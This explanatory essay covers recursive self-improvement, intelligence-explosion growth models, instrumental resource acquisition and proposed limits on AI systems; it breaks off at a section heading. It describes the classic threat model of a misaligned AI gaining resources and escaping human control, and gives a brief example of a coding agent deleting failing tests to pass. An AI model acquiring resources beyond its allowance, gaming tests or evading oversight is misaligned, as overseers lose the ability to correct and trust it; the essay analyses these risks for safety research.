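# Recursive self-improvement, resource acquisition and the case for capacity limits in advanced AI systems

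## What do self-improvement, resource seeking and capacity limits mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which can then help make even more capable ones. Since the 1960s, some writers have feared that a machine improving this way would become too capable for humans to control, gathering money, computing power and other resources along the way. Others doubt that this process would accelerate uncontrollably, or think that an AI could be dangerous without it. People have proposed limits on what an AI pursues, what it can do and how companies develop it. Which of these limits are worth their drawbacks depends on where the danger comes from.

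The argument begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the key passage, reprinted in full in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design even better ones, and Good infers that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

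The first step of this inference, that the machine could design better machines, follows more or less from the definition. The second step, that an explosion would come next, is weaker. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, or that the loop might stall for lack of some input, such as compute (the computing power used to train or run AI). Good was mostly hopeful, but the danger is that the machine might not meet his condition of docility, a point he says people seldom raise outside science fiction.

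### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The argument for recursive self-improvement is older than the phrase. Cunningham and colleagues are unsure where the phrase came from, but they credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it in the 2000s and think he may well have coined it. Its meaning has since drifted a good deal. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms that more than two dozen works have used for this idea and related ones. Most of those terms never caught on beyond the work that introduced them. Four meanings matter here.

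The widest meaning of recursive self-improvement is any feedback from AI to AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. A research note by two economists for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, names the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the phrase this way. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls this "weak recursion" and finds it throughout the history of technology. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railway. Because the wide meaning covers so much other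 technology, the fact that it applies to AI gives little reason for alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about **self-sustaining acceleration**, which is AI progress that speeds up through AI's own contribution while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The inputs have to be fixed because growth in them can also speed up progress. If a company's models improve faster every year but it also buys far more chips every year, the chips might account for all of the extra speed. The test is whether progress would still speed up if the company stopped buying chips and hiring people while the AI went on contributing as before.

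A third group, which includes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the phrase for full automation of AI R&D. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. *Iron Makes Iron* uses "strong recursion" to mean much the same thing. Even full automation can be defined in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish R&D that AI *could* do as well as people, at equal cost, from R&D that AI actually does, since regulation or slow adoption might keep people in their jobs. In Cunningham's survey, the analyst Ajeya Cotra separates the point at which machines can just barely keep a field going without people ("adequacy") from the much later point at which removing the people would raise output ("supremacy"). A fully automated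 laboratory at the adequacy stage might be slower than the one it replaced.

Full automation can therefore occur without self-sustaining acceleration, and vice versa. An AI might do all of the research and still make slower and slower progress because the easy discoveries have already been made. Progress might also accelerate while a fixed number of people continue to work on the research.

The last meaning is an **intelligence explosion**. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use this term for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues use it more narrowly, for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The looser sense is older and more useful for thinking about safety, since a rise in capability could be enormous and still finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls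 the infinite case "singular growth" and also describes growth that outpaces any exponential but never reaches infinity.

Anthropic's use of Claude shows how much these meanings differ. By the company's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Some of that code goes into building the next Claude, so AI is feeding back into AI R&D. The R&D is not fully automated, because people still set the goals, and Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people across the industry were likewise selecting the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough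 for self-sustaining acceleration, although it seems to be strengthening. An explosion is further off still. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore depends on which meaning is used, and anyone who uses the phrase needs to say how much of the work the AI does.

### Whose self?

The word "self" causes a separate confusion. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the self is supposed to be. The question is fair because "self-improvement" covers three different arrangements.

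In one form of recursive self-improvement, an AI changes its own workings and carries on as the same system. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this the "hard" version, in which the AI keeps its memories and goals while it moves to a more efficient design. This is a bigger change than adjusting its weights, the numerical values that training sets.

In another, an AI does the work of human researchers and builds a successor, a different and better system that need not share its memories or goals. The forum post calls this the "easy" version, and Good's argument is mostly about it, since his machine designs better machines.

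Finally, an AI may help people build a successor, as Claude does at Anthropic. People are involved in each round of improvement and can in principle refuse to start the next one.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement often don't distinguish between one system rewriting itself and a series of systems that each build the next. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, for example, describes an AI that improves its own architecture, training process or code, after which the improved version makes further improvements, which could mean either. The difference matters for control because a rule that forbids a running system to alter its own code doesn't stop it from training a new one. Banning both still wouldn't cover a company whose engineers use AI all day. The difference also matters for motive, since an AI that builds a successor with other goals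 might be working against its own.

### Goals and resources

An AI has a goal if it steers towards some outcome across a range of situations, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. A *final goal* is an outcome the system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps with another goal. For example, if a woman buys a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. If her sister came to her instead, she would no longer need the ticket.

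Some instrumental goals, such as getting money, are useful for almost any purpose. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, and gaining resources is the standard example. For an AI, *resource acquisition* means gaining money, compute, access, energy or materials beyond what the system was given. An agent that opens a second cloud account to get more computing time is acquiring resources, while one that only spends its whole assigned budget is not.

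Self-improvement may also be a convergent goal. In a 2007 talk quoted in Cunningham's survey, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro said that any system that acts rationally "will want to self-improve". This is a claim about what would be useful to a rational agent, and the AI systems that companies build may or may not be rational agents.

An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intend, whether or not it is malicious. For example, a coding agent is misaligned if its user wants working software but it tries to pass the tests by any means, including deleting the ones that fail, even though usually nobody would notice.

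### The classic danger argument

With these terms in place, the long-standing case for alarm comes down to five premises:

1. An AI can improve AI.
2. The gains compound, so that each improvement helps to bring about the next.
3. The AI has reason to seek improvement and resources.
4. Its goals are misaligned.
5. People cannot stop it.

If all five hold, the AI grows very powerful, uses that power for something that nobody intended, and stays beyond human control.

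This argument combines several people's work, starting with Good, who supplied the first two premises. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the second more carefully as a "proportionality thesis". In the version Cunningham quotes, increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a designer twice as capable finds designs that are only slightly better, the thesis fails, and self-improvement may slow to a stop after a few rounds. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives a different reason to expect compounding. He told reporters, in the article Fortune carried, that progress gets faster as AI does more of the work, because AI operates much faster than people. That seems right for thinking and coding, but it is less clear for experiments, which may have to wait for compute however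 fast the researcher is.

Omohundro's claim supplies the third premise. For the fifth, Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good's machine would not remain humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This comparison assumes that the gap in ability would be about that large, so it relies on the second premise. The second premise also supports the fifth more generally, because fast growth leaves people little time to notice trouble and respond. But the fifth might hold without fast growth if an AI hid what it was doing, or if people had come to depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

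Much of the dispute over the first premise is about how strongly to read it. The weakest reading, that AI can contribute something to AI R&D, is plainly true by now, as the case of Claude shows. But it gives the argument little support, since the people who supply the goals and check the results can stop doing so. The argument needs an AI that could keep improving AI with little human help. Salvaggio doubts that recent progress points toward such an AI. He argues that models have gained most on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and he does not think this shows that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

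Some writers deny that danger depends on premises 1 and 2. They think an AI that people built by ordinary means, and that never improved anything, could do enormous harm if it were capable enough when first switched on. *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, partly agrees but keeps a mild form of premise 1. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, but he still thinks AI-assisted research under human direction could significantly raise the risks from top AI systems in fields like biomedicine and chemical design. If these writers are right, refuting Good's inference would rule out one route to catastrophe but leave others open, and preventing runaway growth would not be enough to make AI safe.

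### Scope limits, capacity limits and development limits

A **scope limit** is a bound on what a system tries to achieve, or on how far it goes in trying. A thermostat set to 20 degrees stops the heating when the room reaches that temperature, even though the boiler could continue. An equivalent AI system would complete its assigned task to a good enough standard and not look for ways to do more. Scope limits target premise 3, since a system with a modest goal has less use for extra resources. They also weaken premise 4, because a misaligned goal should do less damage if it is tightly limited.

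A **capacity limit** is a bound on what a system can do or draw on, such as its compute, memory, knowledge, tools or ability to modify itself. It works like a speed governor on a hire van, which holds the van to a set speed however hard the driver presses the pedal. Because capacity limits do not depend on an AI's goals, they appeal to anyone who doubts that developers can get those goals right. They bear on premise 1 when they keep an AI away from its own code, and on premise 5 when they keep it weak enough to stop. The obvious worry is that they also restrict an AI whose goals are good.

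A **development limit** is a bound on the process that makes AI systems, such as a cap on training compute or a rule on automated research. Similarly, some building codes forbid a builder to start on the next floor until an inspector has passed the last one. The rule restricts the builder but doesn't govern how the tenants behave afterwards. Development limits on automated research directly target premises 1 and 2, so they appeal most to people who think the danger lies in the self-improvement loop, and less to people who think a single powerful system would be dangerous however it was made.

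The same quantity can be subject to more than one kind of limit. A cap on compute is a capacity limit if it applies to a running AI, and a development limit if it applies to a company training its next model. An AI that merely does not seek more compute has a scope limit, which holds only as long as the AI's goals are what its developers think they are.

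## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fizzle out?

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not say how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build. A more capable AI can put more or better effort into AI R&D, but each further improvement usually takes more effort than the last. Progress speeds up, as Good expected, if effort grows faster than difficulty, and slows down if difficulty grows faster, though it may go a long way first.

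The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this race into a single ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, measured by the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. Gains in the system's intelligence add nothing to optimisation power while people do all the work, but they increase it once the system does much of the work itself.

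Predicting growth from the ratio requires assumptions about how its two parts change. Suppose that an AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom worked through a case in which recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that in this case intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18, so most of the thousandfold rise comes in the final month. Bostrom's assumption about recalcitrance is generous, since research in most fields gets harder as it advances.

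### How strongly capability feeds back

Most recent models use a more flexible equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly further progress depends on existing capability. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which A rises, which gives exponential growth. The speed less than doubles when r is below 1 and more than doubles when r is above 1.

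Small differences in r eventually matter a great deal. The table starts with a capability of 1 and sets k at 0.5 a year.

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 1.61 | 7.6 | 25 | 32 |
| r = 1 | 1.65 | 12 | 90 | 148 |
| r = 1.2 | 1.69 | 32 | 100,000 | infinite |

Growth fizzles out only in the r = 0.8 case, and only in the sense that the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The rate halves over the ten years, but capability still rises 32-fold. After a year, the fastest case in the table is only about 5% ahead of the slowest, and most measures of AI capability are much noisier than that, so early data might not help much in telling the cases apart.

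Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord treats it as a sign that the equation must stop fitting before then, much as exponential growth in an animal population stops when the food runs out. The equation might still describe much of the rise up to the point where it stops fitting.

Ord also shows that the sharp jump at r = 1 comes partly from the choice of equation. If the rate of increase is A × log(A) instead of a power of A, capability grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. He thinks this could happen if, for example, each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of other AI researchers grew. However, if improvement is continuous, only a narrow range of equations produces this result.

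### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The value of r has to come from somewhere, and modellers usually get it from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. His central equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

In Jones's version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way when more of them work on a problem at the same time. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 41%.

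The positive exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to continued growth in the number of researchers.

AI could change this because better AI amounts to more researchers. Suppose an AI can already do research as well as people can, and let A stand for its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute. The amount of AI labour is then the compute, C, multiplied by A. Replacing L with C × A gives:

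dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the earlier equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. With β at 0.7, r is 0.8 and progress slows. (Some authors divide λ by β and call the result r. The threshold is still 1, but their values aren't comparable with these.)

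Ord points out that this derivation is incomplete because it accounts for AI labour becoming more plentiful but not for AI becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on raising its own intelligence whenever that was more effective.

However, the derivation gives a lower bound only if AI can already do all of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops that assumption. He objects that counting researchers this way implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do only some of them. Progress in AI then has two separate effects. It increases the share of tasks that AI can do (capability), and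 it gets more work out of each unit of compute on those tasks (efficiency).

Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains are enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. For example, if AI does 90% of the tasks and extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, people can move to the remaining 10%, but total research effort can rise at most tenfold, however efficient the AI becomes. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, leaving too little for each. Tadepalli proves that self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and that the slower of the two sets the pace. Acceleration depends on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks and doesn't require full automation, which his model never reaches. His estimates for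 current AI put efficiency very close to the threshold.

### Adding chips and money to the loop

The discussion so far has assumed that compute stays fixed, but a successful AI company can buy more chips, and AI might help to design better ones. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a whole economy with two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one research sector raises productivity in others. For example, better software helps chip designers, and better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers. Economic feedback occurs when AI raises output and people reinvest some of that output in compute and research.

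When several feedback loops reinforce one another, each can be weaker than it would need to be alone and growth can still become explosive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the model, that explosive growth would require automating only 13% of tasks if every sector automated the same share. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate, so the effect grows much stronger near the threshold. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods, because past hardware research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly than research elsewhere.

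The 13% looks surprisingly low mainly because the model assumes that abundant AI work can compensate for scarce human work. If it could not, human work would become a bottleneck, adding more AI workers would help less and less, and growth would tail off. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that explosive growth remains possible if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, which is close to Tadepalli's condition on capability.

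The threshold is also a poor guide to timing, since an economy just past it might go many decades without dramatic change. In one illustrative simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and 5% automation of tasks elsewhere. Growth reaches infinity within six years, but the simulation leaves out bottlenecks.

Because compute grows in this model, an explosion in it would show that AI, chips and investment can accelerate together, even if software alone can't. It would not show self-sustaining acceleration in the sense used here. The distinction matters because chip factories and power stations take years to build, and outsiders can see them being built.

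### Can more thinking replace more compute?

AI research takes compute for experiments as well as for running the AI systems that do the research. If a company's AI becomes a thousand times more efficient, the company might have a thousand times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips for their experiments. They could choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and learn more from each, or they could spend most of their time waiting for chips.

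Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between researchers and compute is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for a fixed amount of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute.

Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important and together produce one unit of research effort, and then the number of researchers grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold and would keep rising with more researchers. If it is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double it.

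*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to the feedback loop. With substitutes, the condition for an explosion is that λ is greater than β, as in Jones's model. With complements, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI. Complements would still allow a burst of faster progress until research effort reached the ceiling.

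They then try to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data consist of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They look at how research compute per employee changed as wages changed relative to the price of compute. If companies switch heavily to whichever input gets cheaper, the inputs are probably substitutes.

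The answer depends on what counts as an input. In the first version, the input is raw compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies used so much more of it that its share of their spending grew. This suggests that compute and labor are substitutes, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. This is reasonable, since a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies were therefore spending a growing share of their money on experiments as these became relatively more expensive, which is how buyers treat complements. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically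 indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

I would be wrong to treat the two estimates as equally solid evidence.

The data behind both versions are thin, which weakens the second more. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the data contain no real variation in one of the two inputs. But accounting for training compute changes the first version's answer, which should not happen if that version is right. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates. The study shows why the elasticity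 matters, but it does not establish whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

### Work that has to happen in order

Even with plenty of compute, a large number of AI researchers might not be able to work productively in parallel. Jones's λ allows for some duplication, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. He gives the example that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

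AI research has similar sequences. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side without making any single run much shorter. Researchers also have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems may be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from that, after which the limit would apply again at a higher level.

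He therefore adds a third quantity, the technology for dividing up research and putting the results back together. If it improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the earlier models hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody has good measurements of how fast this technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see at what group size extra agents stop helping.

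### Why generation time matters

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps, and each step takes time. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. His main result is that the generation time determines whether growth can be singular, reaching infinity at a finite date.

Suppose an AI's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If the growth is continuous, capability reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, with each new system adding A² to the capability of the last, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every step. It could reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps got shorter.

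Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times, added together for ever, come to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability, added together for ever, have no upper limit.

The first condition allows infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on meet it because they add up to 2, but generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their total grows slowly but without limit.

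Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If generation times shrink as 1/n, where n is the generation number, growth isn't singular even if every generation multiplies capability by a huge and growing factor. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, growth is singular even when the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Singular growth thus depends much more on shortening each generation than on increasing the gain from it.

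In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a hypothetical case in which AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

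Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a quarter of a year, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip. The first three doublings take 3.5 years, as before, and bring speed to 8 times its starting level. The next two take a quarter of a year each, so at year 4, when speed would have become infinite without this limit, it is 32 times its starting level. From then on it doubles four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. Speed never becomes infinite, but it still reaches more than 8,000 times its starting level by the end of year 6.

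Ord thinks there is very likely some limit to how short the loop can get. An AI can already rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but the gains from that would probably run out soon if the underlying model stayed the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. He sketches a plausible course in which progress starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the loop, settles into much faster exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and then levels off.

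*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Once there is plenty of research, the length of the development cycle limits how fast the feedback can build up, and growing difficulty can later end the build-up. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the feedback can sustain itself across the whole field even when it is too weak to do so in any one company, so watching a single company may not be enough to detect it.

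Ord stresses that none of this makes a finite explosion safe. Even if research ran at a constant ten times its previous speed, it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Thorstad's doubts and the replies

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis. In his version, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes that their intelligence would grow in this way.

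Thorstad begins with how much growth the hypothesis needs. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold, so most advocates assume sustained, faster-than-exponential growth. But fast growth often slows. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that one well-known model, published in 1960, projected an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its advocates must provide correspondingly strong evidence.

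Thorstad's next reason is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but only because an enormous increase in labour and capital made up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad sees no reason why AI research would be different. He also points to bottlenecks. According to the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that no algorithm runs faster than its slowest part, that some parts have little room for improvement, and that physical resources are limited.

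The modellers' main reply is that their equations already include diminishing returns. An explosion can occur even as ideas get harder to find, but research effort must grow faster than the difficulty does. Automation would make that effort grow along with the technology.

Thorstad's example of computer chips supports the case for explosive growth. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 comes to about 21 doublings, or roughly a 3-million-fold improvement. Over the same period, the effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Chips therefore improved by about five doublings for each doubling of difficulty, which in Jones's model would put λ at about five times β, far above the threshold. This shows that a large fall in research productivity is compatible with explosive growth if the researchers multiply as fast as the technology improves. It doesn't show that chip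 progress is about to become explosive, because making chips also takes factories, capital and time.

The reply to the argument from bottlenecks is weaker. A bottleneck stops acceleration only if nobody can widen it fast enough, which is why Tadepalli and Davidson and colleagues emphasize how quickly AI takes over new tasks. But they can't show that AI will keep taking over tasks quickly enough. Ord's results support Thorstad on this point. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole course of the feedback, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it. Monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a singularity, yet if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would never reach infinity.

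Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against confident predictions of growth through many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against a shorter period of acceleration, which requires only that effort grow faster than difficulty for a while and might still be dangerous.

### What would stop the growth

Physical limits would eventually stop the speed-up. A computer of finite size has a finite supply of energy, has to get rid of its heat, and can't send signals faster than light. An AI that used all the energy of the Sun would have to expand to other stars to get more, and the volume of space within its reach would grow only with the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

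Growth would probably stop well before that. Ord lists several lower limits. Silicon chips may stop improving far short of the physical limits of computing, and neural networks may fall far short of the best possible use of those chips. Training data lack much of what people know but never write down. Some problems, such as predicting chaotic systems, may be unsolvable at any level of intelligence, and even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. The first self-improving AI might also get stuck early because of flaws in its own design.

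A measure of capability can reach infinity without breaking any of these limits. Suppose engineers measure an AI by the average time between its mistakes. If it stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, that time becomes infinite, which only means that its success rate on those tasks has reached 100%. It might still be very bad at other tasks, so an infinite score on such a narrow measure isn't evidence of unlimited intelligence.

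The height of the limit may matter less than how soon AI gets near it. Suppose the limit is well above 1,000 times the starting capability in the table, and AI becomes dangerous at 1,000 times. AI reaches that point in about seven and a half years with r at 1.2, about 14 years with r at 1, and about 30 years with r at 0.8, the case that fizzles out.

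## How strong is the self-improvement loop today?

The growth models give the threshold at which acceleration would begin, but whether AI companies have reached it has to be measured. Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt in September 2026 and estimated that the feedback was somewhat below the threshold. In November METR, the non-profit evaluator, reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The two results are consistent, because feedback below the threshold would roughly double the pace at a company that keeps adding staff and chips.

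### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues measure feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to train a model of a given ability.

Better algorithms affect further algorithmic progress in two ways. They affect it directly, usually by making the next improvement harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which can then do more of the research. Acceleration sustains itself if the two effects together exceed 1:

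direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress) > 1

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the speed of algorithmic progress by 0.4%. The indirect effect, through AI capability, must then add more than 0.6% for the total to exceed 1%. This total percentage is the exponent r from the growth equations, so the same threshold of 1 applies. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so crossing the threshold depends heavily on the indirect effect.

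### The September estimate

To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, so that it can compare models that took different tests. A point on the index has no natural meaning, but as a guide to its size, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

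The calibration has three parts:

- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that go into research. A doubling of research effort has therefore bought about one doubling of efficiency, which gives a return of 1.
- **Effect of algorithms on capability.** In Epoch's data, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points on the index, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does as much.
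- **Effect of capability on research.** Hardly anyone has measured this, so they work out how large it would have to be.

The product of the three is more than 1 only if each point on the index adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. By this test, Anthropic would have self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its R&D 15% more productive.

For comparison, they estimate how much each point has recently added to productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, so they assume AI provided no gain then. Sixteen points later, Anthropic staff said in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview model that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A rate of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

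The fourfold figure is unreliable, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means AI helps Anthropic as much as having its staff do four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent put the change in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point.

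However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth across the whole process of building a model. Using that number in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. A lower estimate of 2.5-fold growth raises the threshold to about 18%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would mean that each unit of research effort produces less progress and that the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding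 models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

In a research note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for deciding whether acceleration has begun.

### What METR found at Anthropic

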